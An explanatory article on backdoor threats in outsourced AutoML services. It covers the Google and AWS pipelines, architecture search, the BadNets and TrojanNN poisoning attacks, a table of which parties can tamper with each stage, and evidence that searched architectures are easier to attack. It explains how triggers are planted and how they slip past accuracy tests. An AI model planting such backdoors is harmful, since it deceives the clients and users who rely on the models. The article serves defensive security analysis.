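# Backdoors in outsourced AutoML: what a client hands over, how each stage can be subverted, and what can be checked

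## What an AutoML service does and what a backdoor is

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software turns raw data into a working model without an engineer directing each step. Cloud companies sell it as a service. A client uploads data and specifies what to predict. The provider's software then prepares the data, chooses a model design, trains the model and often runs it afterwards. The client may see little of this process.

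This arrangement raises a security problem because a model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on with a chosen input pattern called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify signs correctly unless they have a particular sticker on them.

### One job, from upload to running model

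Google Cloud's *AutoML training overview* lists six steps for the client, the same for images and tables: prepare the data, create a dataset, train, evaluate, request predictions and interpret them. Most of the service's work happens in the training step. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* breaks that step into components for tabular data, which are reasonably representative of a typical job.

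The first step is data preparation, in which Google's pipeline splits the data into training, evaluation and test sets. AWS's comparable service, *SageMaker Autopilot*, also identifies the type of problem, handles missing values, puts numbers on a common scale and selects which columns to use.

The pipeline then searches for a good model by choosing an architecture and hyperparameters. The architecture is the layers and connections of a neural network, as distinct from its trained weights. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each step). Hyperparameter search works by trial and error. The pipeline trains a model with one combination of settings, measures the result and chooses the next combination. Five learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths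 of regularization (a penalty that discourages the model from memorizing its examples) already make 60 combinations. Google's tabular pipeline handles architecture and hyperparameters in a single component, which trains a model for every candidate. The candidates include neural networks and boosted trees, which are chains of small decision trees.

About ten of the best candidates go forward to final training. The pipeline trains each of them several times on different portions of the data (cross-validation) and combines the results into an ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly. If the client wants a model that is faster and cheaper to run, an optional step produces a smaller version. The software checks that the result is a valid model and uploads it. Evaluation on the test set is also optional and is listed last, after the upload.

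Autopilot can deploy the trained model automatically by creating an endpoint, a network address where other programs send data and receive predictions. *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot*, a paper on the service, explains that this step is automated because the handover from scientists to engineers is complicated by each side's limited expertise. Some services also let the client export the model. *Creating an AutoML Tables end-to-end workflow on Cloud AI Platform Pipelines* (2020) describes this option in an earlier Google product, where the client could serve the exported model in a container, a software package that runs on any suitable machine.

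The client eventually repeats the job because the data change. To save time, Google Cloud lets the client reuse the tuning result from an earlier run of the tabular workflow. The second model then has new weights but still uses choices made in the first run.

### How a search finds an architecture

Neural architecture search (NAS) differs from ordinary hyperparameter search mainly in the structure of the search space. In *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), White, Safari and colleagues explain that the possible values of one hyperparameter usually do not depend on the others, whereas an architecture is a graph in which operations feed into one another. An earlier survey with the same main title (2018) divided NAS methods along three dimensions, and this division is still used.

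- The search space is the set of architectures that the search may return. Common ones range from a few thousand members to more than 10^20.
- The search strategy decides which architecture to try next. It may use reinforcement learning, an evolutionary algorithm that mutates the best candidates so far, or gradient descent.
- The performance estimate predicts how good a candidate would be, preferably without training it in full.

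*DARTS* (Differentiable Architecture Search; Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) is the standard example of the gradient approach. It searches for a small building block, the cell, and stacks copies of it to make the network. A cell is a graph whose arrows all point forward. Each node holds an intermediate result (for images, a grid of extracted features), and each edge applies an operation to the result it carries. A node adds up the results arriving from earlier nodes. In the image experiments, a cell had seven nodes and each edge had eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution (a small filter that slides over the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarizes neighbouring values), identity (which passes its input on unchanged), and "zero" (which means no connection).

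Choosing one of eight operations on each edge is a discrete problem, and gradient descent cannot work on it directly. Liu and colleagues therefore put all eight on the edge at once and mix their outputs. Each operation $o$ has an adjustable score $\alpha_o$, and its share in the mixture is the softmax of the scores:

$$\text{share}(o) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}$$

If three operations score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. All scores start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and deletes the rest.

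The scores and the network's weights depend on each other, and DARTS fits them on different data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\, \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

The right-hand part fits the weights $w$ to the training data for a given architecture $\alpha$. The left-hand part picks the architecture whose fitted weights do best on separate validation data. Training the weights to completion for every small change of $\alpha$ would take far too much computation, so DARTS approximates this with a single training step and alternates between updating $w$ and $\alpha$.

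Fitting the scores and the weights on separate data lowers the error. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues held out half the training images as validation data and reached a test error of 2.76%. When they fitted scores and weights together on all the data, one version of the search ended at 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% of a random search. Random search also came close to DARTS's 2.76%, which shows that much of a good result comes from the search space rather than the search itself.

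After the DARTS search, Liu and colleagues discard the weights of the network they trained. They then build a larger network from the chosen cell and train it from random values, so the final model keeps only the architecture from the search.

### Supernets and early judgement

The DARTS network with every operation on every edge is a supernet, a large network that contains many candidate architectures sharing the same weights. A supernet with five possible operations at each of ten places needs only 50 operations but contains 5^10, or nearly ten million, architectures. To evaluate one, the search switches off the rest of the supernet and measures the candidate's accuracy with the weights it inherits.

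This works only if the ranking under inherited weights resembles the ranking after full training. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) treats that as the key to success, and its method trains one randomly drawn candidate at each step so that the shared weights suit all of them. Whether the rankings agree is disputed. White and colleagues cite evidence on both sides and conclude that agreement depends on the search space, the training technique and the dataset, and is hard to predict in a given case.

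Searches without a supernet make a similar compromise. For example, the commercial service described in Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* runs about 2,000 short trials, each a reduced version of the real training, and then trains the best ten candidates in full. In one of Google's costed examples, a trial takes about three hours on two graphics processors (GPUs) and a full training run takes about nine days on four. The trials cost roughly $15,000 in total and the ten full runs $8,000. At that rate, training all 2,000 candidates in full would cost about $1.6 million.

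The short trials can also mislead. Google Cloud's *Proxy task design* requires a check on 10 to 20 models that the short trials rank them in the same order as full training does. In one of its examples the correlation was −0.03, so the trials were practically useless for predicting the final order. Judging models early also favours architectures that learn quickly, and *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) links this preference to vulnerability to attack.

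### Backdoors, triggers and two numbers

For images, the usual way to write a triggered input is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the attacker's pattern, $m$ is a mask of the same size, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. Values in between blend the two, giving a translucent trigger. For a trigger of one bright pixel in a 28 × 28 image, 783 of the 784 mask entries are 0. An input-aware trigger is computed separately for each image, so $m$ and $p$ vary with $x$. Pang and colleagues use the shorter notation $x + r$, where $r$ is the trigger.

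A model with a backdoor gives the right answer for $x$ and the attacker's chosen answer, the target class, for $x'$. Measuring it therefore takes two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wants. Suppose a model gets 9,400 of 10,000 clean images right, and sends 980 of 1,000 triggered images to the target class:

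$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{9{,}400}{10{,}000} = 94\% \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{980}{1{,}000} = 98\%$$

The 1,000 triggered images should exclude any that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor but with the same accuracy would show an "attack success rate" of around 10%. A client cannot infer the 98% attack success rate from the 94% accuracy, and can compute it only if they have the trigger.

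People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which also make a model err on a doctored input. To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change to the input that fools a finished model that no one has tampered with. A backdoor requires the attacker to tamper with the model before delivery, which lets them choose almost any trigger, including one that looks innocent.

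Data poisoning is the practice of adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor or simply to make the model perform worse. An ordinary accuracy test tends to reveal the latter kind of sabotage. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) notes that a validation set would have exposed an earlier attack that poisoned 10% of the training data and got a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time.

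### BadNets and the outsourced-training attack

*BadNets* is the origin of the backdoor attack on outsourced training. In its scenario a user sends an architecture and a training set to a trainer and gets back trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the model on held-out data that the trainer has never seen and accepts it only above a set accuracy. The trainer may do anything during training, including changes to the data and the settings, as long as the model passes. (In Google's tabular pipeline, by contrast, the service itself cuts the test set out of the data the client has uploaded.)

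Gu and colleagues inserted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied a random portion of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave the copies the label that the attacker wanted, and trained as usual on the enlarged set. Training lowers the total error over all examples, which now include clean images with true labels and triggered images with false ones. The simplest way to lower the error on both is to learn the real task and also learn to recognize the trigger. Both are learned in the model's weights, so this is a weight backdoor.

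The first experiment used handwritten digits and a small network with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the real images. Gu and colleagues tried the single pixel with all 90 pairs of true and false digits. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly, while the attack failed on no more than 0.09% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. They also found filters in the network's first layer that detected the trigger.

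The second experiment, on photographs of US traffic signs, is closer to a real use. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The goal was to make the model classify stop signs with a trigger on them as speed-limit signs.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stop signs read as speed limits when triggered |
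|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the models would pass validation. That seems right for the square and the flower, but the bomb model lost 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs. A client who compared it class by class with an honestly trained model would have had reason to be suspicious. The digit results show that an attacker can leave even less evidence. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

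Partial retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic-sign model, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly above the 72.7% of a counterpart without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, it scored only 61.6%, while the counterpart scored 70.2%. The neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers they had kept. Discarding all the delivered weights and retraining from scratch on clean data would have removed them.

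In *BadNets*, the attacker cannot change the network's architecture, because the user specifies it and receives only weights. Gu and colleagues note that this rules out the simplest backdoor design, a second network that runs beside the first, detects the trigger and overrides the answer. An AutoML provider often picks the architecture too, so it can also deliver an architectural backdoor, which is built into the network's structure and can survive retraining with new weights.

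## Who controls each stage, and what differs from a hand-built pipeline

The attacker in *BadNets* was a dishonest trainer who controlled one stage of the work. An AutoML job has more stages, and more people can interfere with them. The provider may be dishonest. One of its employees may act without its knowledge (an insider), or an outsider may break into the platform (an intruder). Someone may publish a backdoored component, such as a software library or pretrained model, that the provider reuses. A person who contributes data to the client's training set may poison it without access to the platform.

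A dishonest provider, an insider and an intruder can make the same changes at any given stage, so the table groups them as "platform". But an insider or an intruder may have access to only some stages, and has to hide from the provider as well as the client.

| Stage | Who can alter it | What they could change | What the client sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Data contributor | Examples and their labels | The whole dataset |
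| Preparing data | Platform; publisher of a library | Labels, columns, the split between training and test data | At most a report on the data |
| Architecture search | Platform; publisher of architecture code or search software | The search space, the ranking of candidates, the winner | The winning architecture, if the client can export the model |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Platform; publisher of tuning software | The range of settings tried, the final choice | Sometimes a list of the chosen settings |
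| Training | Platform; publisher of pretrained weights or a training library | The examples, their order, the weights themselves | Accuracy figures, and the weights if the client can export them |
| Evaluation | Platform | The test examples, the reported figures | A report |
| Export | Platform; publisher of a conversion tool | Operations in the saved model, the software that runs it | A model file and a container |
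| Serving | Platform | Which model answers, what goes in and what comes out | Predictions |
| Retraining | All of the above | Any of the above | A new version with new figures |

Poisoned examples are only one way to plant a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes two others from earlier research. An attacker can show the model unaltered training examples in a chosen order, or edit the weights of a finished model by hand. A client therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by confirming that the provider used the right data.

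When a vendor reuses components, the client has to trust more people. According to Domino's *AutoML Studio*, the software company's AutoML product runs on AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML library. Domino's clients therefore depend on AutoGluon's maintainers too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) identifies three places where an architectural backdoor could enter: the code that defines an architecture, the search pipeline, and the compiler or export tool that converts the finished model.

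The table lists opportunities for attack, but there is little evidence of real attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in production. They consider the data contributor a credible threat because many models learn from crowdsourced or scraped data. Such an attack gets harder as the number of examples to be planted grows, because online platforms moderate content and data collectors can limit how much they take from one source. They assume that the training platform is trustworthy, so they do not address a dishonest provider.

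### Four levels of delivery

How much of this a client can check depends on what the provider hands over.

| What the provider delivers | What the client can inspect | What the client can redo |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | Every layer and connection | Tuning, training and evaluation |
| Architecture plus hyperparameters | The same, and the settings | Training and evaluation, and tuning if the client doubts the settings |
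| Trained weights, with their architecture | The same, and the weights and internal workings on any input | Evaluation and further training; training from scratch if the client has suitable data and code |
| Hosted endpoint | Predictions and the provider's reports | Evaluation, by sending inputs |

Bober-Irizar and colleagues place fine-tuning between using a delivered model unchanged and retraining it from scratch. In fine-tuning, the client continues training the delivered weights on new data, and a backdoor in those weights may fade as a result. A client who receives only an architecture has to train it from scratch, so the remaining risk from the provider is in the architecture itself.

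A client who retrains on the same data may not get rid of a backdoor that a data contributor planted, because the new model can learn it again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that hyperparameters, though they cannot store a backdoor, affect how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn one.

With a hosted endpoint, the client can test only the model that the provider chooses to run. The client cannot prove from the predictions that the provider is still running the model that passed an earlier test.

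### What Google and Amazon hand over

Google still sells AutoML, now as part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* lists classification and object detection for images, and classification, regression and forecasting for tabular data. Google Cloud shut down AutoML for text in June 2025 and for video in July 2025, and directs those clients to its Gemini language models.

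Google Cloud's *Export AutoML tabular models* describes how a client can export classification and regression models as a TensorFlow SavedModel, a standard format that holds a model's operations and weights. Google does not allow the export of tabular forecasting models, so a forecasting client has to use Google's hosting. The client runs an exported model inside a server container downloaded from Google, and has to download new versions of the container to get bug fixes. Inspecting only the model file therefore leaves out the container, which also handles the client's data.

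A client that exports its model also loses Vertex Explainable AI, a Google checking tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The tool works only on models that Google hosts. Google Cloud plans to shut it down in March 2027 and recommends open-source alternatives.

AWS tells its clients more about how the service arrived at a model. AWS's *Autopilot notebooks generated to manage AutoML tasks* describes two notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) and a report. One notebook describes the data, the other contains the plan for generating candidate models, and the report covers the best candidate's performance. The client can edit the plan to change the algorithms, data preparation or hyperparameter ranges, and run it again. Autopilot also lists each candidate's hyperparameters, according to AWS's *View model details*. The Barking Iguana blog post *When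 to Use SageMaker Autopilot for Tabular Classification* explains that the winning model arrives as a compressed file.

This is close to the level of architecture plus hyperparameters, except that the tuning jobs the notebooks start run on machines rented from AWS, even when the client runs the notebooks on their own computer. A client who wants to take training out of the provider's hands has to move those jobs elsewhere. Google's tabular workflow presents a similar difficulty. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform notebook tutorials* teaches clients to reuse search results, but only within Google's own pipeline.

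Autopilot's future is less clear than that of Google's product. AWS began moving its interface into another product, SageMaker Canvas, in November 2023. Users of SageMaker Studio Classic can still use the old interface, according to AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code*, and programmers can call the service directly. The explanations in Autopilot's reports come from SageMaker Clarify, according to BigDATAwire's *AWS Adds Explainability to SageMaker* (2021). The website Private DevOps lists Clarify among the services that AWS closed to new customers in July 2026, so a new client should confirm which reports they will get before relying on them.

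### What changes when no engineer designs the model

A client who outsources only the training usually specifies the architecture, as in *BadNets*, while an AutoML client leaves that choice to a search. The difference is smaller in practice. Bober-Irizar and colleagues call it extremely common for practitioners to copy model definitions from open-source projects. They note that even standard networks circulate in several versions, with small differences that affect performance. An engineer who copies one without reading it does not know exactly what architecture they have specified. AutoML clients may also have some control over the search, as in Autopilot, where they can restrict it to algorithms they know.

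A client who ordered a particular published network can also check the delivered one against its specification, layer by layer, and demand an explanation for any additional branch. When the architecture comes from a search, no design is specified in advance, so the client has nothing equivalent to check against. Strange wiring is not evidence of tampering either. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that searched networks often contain parts that people find hard to inspect, and that even randomly wired networks have achieved competitive accuracy.

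The search space can partly replace the missing design. If a provider declares that it searched with the eight operations of DARTS, it would have to explain a ninth operation in the delivered network, or a connection that the search space does not allow. The check works only if the provider discloses the search space and the client trusts that disclosure. It would also miss a malicious branch made entirely of permitted parts, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues say their architectural backdoor needs only common components.

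A design specification helps only if someone carefully compares the network with it. Childress and colleagues report a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a network. This result is a reason not to rely on human inspection in either kind of pipeline. A hand-built network has the advantage that a program can compare it with its specification and find every difference.

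AutoML also changes who does the testing. Where the provider picks the test set, as in Google's tabular pipeline, a dishonest provider could train on the test examples or report false figures. AWS's *Explainability report*, on text classifiers, suggests that clients can use AWS-generated explanations in audits and to meet regulatory requirements. An auditor who relied on these explanations alone would have no evidence independent of the provider.

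This is the easiest difference to undo. The client can withhold some data before uploading the rest, then test the finished model on it without the provider. This exposes inflated accuracy figures, although a backdoored model can still pass. Hand-built pipelines have the same weakness when the engineers who built a model also test it, but their employer can have someone else run the test.

### Is a hand-built pipeline safer?

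Engineers who build a model themselves also import code, data and models from strangers. In the second attack that Gu and colleagues studied, the user downloads a pretrained model from a public repository and adapts it, without outsourcing any training. Childress and colleagues list incidents that used this sort of route. In December 2022, an attacker hijacked a dependency of the test versions of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. In February 2024, malware turned up in models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Both incidents involved conventional malware rather than model backdoors, but a backdoor could be delivered the same way.

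A commercial scanner cited by Childress and colleagues has also found patterns resembling architectural backdoors in public models on Hugging Face. It examined 4.47 million model versions and raised about 352,000 security findings of all kinds, including these patterns, in 51,700 models. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the suspected backdoors can be triggered, and a scanner that looks for unusual structures will also flag harmless ones. The figures are better evidence of how much unvetted material engineers can download than of how many backdoors exist.

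A large provider may also protect its systems better than the client could. One participant in *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) worked at a startup and preferred a big cloud company because his firm could not afford a dedicated security team. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suspect that engineers outside major enterprises lack the expertise to choose among published backdoor defences.

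Both points are fair, and they may decide the question of intruders for a small company. But they do not help against a dishonest provider, and an intruder who gets into a large platform can reach many clients at once. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, hosted services also restrict what clients can see and change during training, which makes it hard to add defences. The owner of a hand-built pipeline has more ways to detect an attack and can replace a suspect part without asking the provider, though the pipeline is not necessarily harder to attack.

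### How practitioners decide to trust the result

These extra checks on a model are useful only if clients want to use them. The available studies are small, but they suggest that people base their trust on things other than these checks.

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, showed 20 students with machine learning experience screenshots from IBM's AutoML product, which had built four models for deciding loan applications. Every student saw the basic display and a version that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had constructed new columns. With the basic display, 17 of the 20 said they would not deploy any of the models, but 16 said they would deploy one when they saw the version with the addition. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

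The addition did not change the models, and neither the charts nor the diagram would have revealed tampering. The students may have been right to trust the tool more once they understood it better, but the result is worrying for security because a dishonest provider can produce attractive charts as easily as an honest one.

The same students ranked 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. Performance figures came first. The model types the software had considered came 20th, the split between training and test data 24th, the hyperparameters 26th and the method of tuning them last. An attacker on the platform could interfere with all of these low-ranked items. The students were making a hypothetical decision, so professionals with real money at stake might rank the information differently.

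Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work, nine of them on commercial platforms. Two described AutoML as a "double black-box", because it adds a hidden process to a model that is already hard to understand. Three checked the results by hand. One had used a platform that reported only a single performance measure. Another two followed the process, for example by checking whether the learning curves made sense. The interviewees complained mainly about customization, transparency and privacy, and the obstacles that Sun and colleagues identified did not include deliberate tampering.

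Some interviewees were also wrong about what the services offered. One said that cloud AutoML does not let users export a model, and another said that Google's and Amazon's platforms did not support tabular data. The interviews took place in 2022, but Google's AutoML Tables already supported both tabular data and model export by 2020. A client should read the current documentation rather than rely on a colleague's memory.

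The most relevant interviewee worked in finance. Her company ran its existing credit-scoring model and the AutoML model on the same batch of cases, and treated a large difference in scores as a sign of trouble. This is a good test for a broken model, but it would miss a backdoor unless the batch happened to contain the trigger, because without the trigger a backdoored model would match the existing model's scores as closely as a clean one.

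Newer evidence is scarce. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AutoML in human resources, still cites the 2020 study by Drozdal and colleagues for the claim that a lack of transparency affects users' trust.

### A bank commissions a loan classifier

Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. It has 200,000 past applications with known outcomes and receives 100,000 new ones a year. An attacker makes the model approve any application with a specific, unusual combination of entries, and accomplices submit 50 of these a year for $20,000 each. The bank could lose up to $1 million a year, but the fraudulent applications are only 0.05% of the new ones, too few to visibly change the model's accuracy.

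A hosted endpoint would take the least work. The provider's security staff would guard the model, but the bank could not examine it or prevent the provider from replacing it. The bank would also depend on the provider's product plans. In November 2025, AWS closed Amazon Fraud Detector to new customers but let existing customers stay (AWS, 2025). Google's older AutoML language models stopped working in May 2024, including those that clients had already deployed.

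If the bank takes the trained weights instead, it can run the model on its own machines and keep an exact copy for investigators. It can also test as many made-up applications as it likes without the provider knowing. However, any backdoor the provider added during training would still be in the model, and the bank would have to find it.

If the bank has the architecture and hyperparameters, it can train the model itself, since models for tabular data are usually small enough to make this practical. This is especially attractive if the search picks boosted trees. The training data determines each tree's structure, much as it determines a neural network's weights, so there is hardly any architecture for the provider to subvert. A bank that grows new trees with its own copy of a standard library takes only the settings from the provider. If the search picks a neural network, the bank needs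 someone to inspect the architecture, or it can insist on a published one.

Taking only the architecture would add the work of tuning for little benefit, because bad settings mainly help an attacker who has also poisoned the data. Dishonest brokers, for example, could have poisoned it through some of the past applications, but then the bank should examine the brokers' data whichever level it chooses.

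For this bank, the best choice is to get the architecture and hyperparameters, provided it has staff who can train a model. Neither Google nor AWS sells quite that, but the bank could train a model using Autopilot's candidate notebook and list of settings. A bank without such staff would be better off taking the weights than the endpoint, unless its own systems are so poorly protected that an intruder is the greater danger.

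Whichever level it chooses, the bank should withhold perhaps 20,000 past applications before uploading anything. If the model is right about 90% of the time, a test on that many cases measures its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.004$$

This protects the bank from false accuracy claims but not from the 50 fraudulent applications. To look for those, the bank could continue the finance company's comparison after deployment by running its own old model beside the new one on every live application. If the two disagree on 5% of cases, staff would have 5,000 a year to review. They could start with applications that the new model approved and the old one rejected with high confidence.

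## Why searched architectures can be easier to attack even when the provider is honest

An honest provider can still deliver a vulnerable architecture, because the search selects for accuracy, and an accurate network can also be unusually easy to fool, copy or corrupt. Pang and colleagues tested for this in a 2022 USENIX Security paper.

### Five attacks on 17 architectures

The study compared ten searched architectures with seven hand-designed ones. Nine of the searched architectures came from published NAS methods, including DARTS, and the tenth was drawn at random from the search space. The hand-designed ones included VGG, a plain stack of convolutions; ResNet, in which skip connections carry a block's input past the block unchanged; and DenseNet, which links all its layers with skip connections.

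Every network was trained the same way on three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet32 (60 classes). The searched networks were often more accurate. On CIFAR-10 they scored 96.7% to 97.2%, against 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones. On ImageNet32 the best searched network beat the best hand-designed one by 2.9 percentage points. But the searched networks tended to do worse under all five attacks.

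| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | The finished model, or just its predictions | On CIFAR-10, over 90% success against searched models when aiming for the second most likely class, and over 75% for the least likely |
| Data poisoning with random labels | Access to the training data | With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, searched models lost about 4 points more accuracy than hand-designed ones |
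| Backdoor | Control over the weights | On CIFAR-10, close to 100% ASR on most searched models, with clean accuracy down less than 3 points |
| Copying the model | Its predictions | Copies of searched models matched the originals more closely |
| Membership inference (finding out whether an example was in the training data) | Its predictions | On CIFAR-100, searched models scored over 0.05 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |

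For the backdoor, Pang and colleagues used an attack called TrojanNN. BadNets uses a fixed trigger, while TrojanNN adjusts the trigger $r$ and the weights $\theta$ together:

$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x+r),\,t)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second makes it assign triggered images to the target class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On searched networks, the attack could achieve both goals with less compromise. The trigger was a translucent patch of 3 × 3 pixels.

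Hand-designed networks can also be backdoored. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) used BadNets to poison 5% of a small ResNet's training data and got a 97% attack success rate, with 92% accuracy on clean data. An attacker who controls training will usually succeed on both searched and hand-designed networks, so the choice of architecture matters more when the attacker has less power.

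If the provider is honest, a TrojanNN attacker would have to be an insider or an intruder, or would have to tamper with the model after delivery. Evasion, copying and membership inference are possible even if everyone who handled the model was honest. The case of a malicious data contributor remains open. Random wrong labels do not plant a backdoor, TrojanNN requires more access than a contributor has, and Pang and colleagues did not measure whether searched networks learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples.

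Searched networks also shared weaknesses. Out of 1,000 test images, more than 300 produced adversarial examples that worked on seven searched networks, compared with fewer than 10 for seven hand-designed networks. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because seven was the whole hand-designed group but only part of the searched group. If the contrast holds, an attacker who studies one client's model learns something about other clients' models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern for natural backdoors, which are triggers that happen to work on a model nobody has tampered with. Most of those triggers worked better on networks from the same architecture family than on others.

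### From early judgement to an easy target

Pang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the practice of judging candidate architectures before they finish training, which keeps the search's compute manageable. Partway through training, an architecture that learns quickly looks better than one that learns slowly but would end up equally good, so the search favours fast learners.

Fast learning depends on the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss most steeply. Training takes steps in the opposite direction. Two properties make those steps more effective:

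- Smooth loss means that the gradient changes little from one point to the next, so a step has roughly the effect that the gradient predicts.
- Low gradient variance means that different training examples give similar gradients, so a small batch is a good guide to the whole dataset.

The researchers found both properties in searched networks. They plotted the loss around trained models and saw flatter surfaces for DARTS and another searched network than for ResNet and DenseNet. Before training, gradient variance was more than 100 times lower in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. During training, it rose in the searched networks but hardly changed in the hand-designed ones, so the difference was smaller in the finished models that an attacker would face.

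Low gradient variance and a smooth loss can also help an attacker. The main attack in the evasion experiments was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps and uses the gradient to choose each one. If the gradient is reliable, fewer steps are wasted. An attacker who sees only predictions has to estimate the gradient from many queries, and both properties make that easier.

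For poisoning, Pang and colleagues borrow a result from optimization theory. With a constant step size $\alpha$, it simplifies to

$$\text{expected excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{D^2 + \sigma^2 T\alpha^2}{T\,(2\alpha - L\alpha^2)}$$

The excess loss is the gap between the trained model and the best fit to the training data. $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to that best fit, $T$ is the number of steps, $\sigma^2$ is the gradient variance, and $L$ is smaller when the loss is smoother. With $D = 1$, $T = 100$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $L = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound is 0.2. Cutting the variance to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.10, and halving $L$ as well lowers it to about 0.07. A network with a lower bound may fit its training data more tightly, including any wrong labels, and so do worse on new images. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that searched networks fit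 poisoned data more closely.

Another part of the theory looks wrong. Pang and colleagues try to prove that a loss that is smooth with respect to the weights is also smooth with respect to the input, which matters because evasion changes the input. One step assumes that if the squares of $n$ numbers add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, but they always add up to at least 1. The plots of loss against input, which do not depend on this proof, also showed smoother surfaces for searched networks.

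The explanation is least developed for backdoors. Pang and colleagues argue that a backdoor attack combines evasion with poisoning, so a network vulnerable to both should also be vulnerable to backdoors, but they leave out the detailed analysis.

### Wide, shallow cells and skip connections

The preference for fast learners should also be visible in the cells that the search designs. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that wide, shallow cells are easier to train. A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path through it, and its width is the combined width of the intermediate nodes that connect directly to its inputs. The nine cells from published methods had an average depth of about 2.8 and an average width 3.3 times that of a single node.

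Five of the nine also had more than one skip connection, the operation that DARTS calls identity. Designers use skip connections because they let the gradient pass through a network more directly, but this also gives an attacker a more accurate gradient.

To test this account, Pang and colleagues modified the DARTS cell. They increased its depth to five in one version, replaced its skip connections with convolutions in another, and did both in a third. The results are for CIFAR-10.

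| Version | Evasion success, second most likely class | Evasion success, least likely class | Backdoor ASR | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points |

Depth affected the backdoor more than skip connections did. Even with both changes, the trigger still worked on about five images out of six. The larger loss of clean accuracy makes the backdoor easier to notice in an accuracy test, but if nobody notices it, the client ends up with a worse model.

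The same changes, especially the deeper cell, made poisoning more damaging. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper cells have more trouble fitting both the clean and the poisoned data. This result fits poorly with their account of backdoors, because a change that increased the damage from poisoning reduced the backdoor's success.

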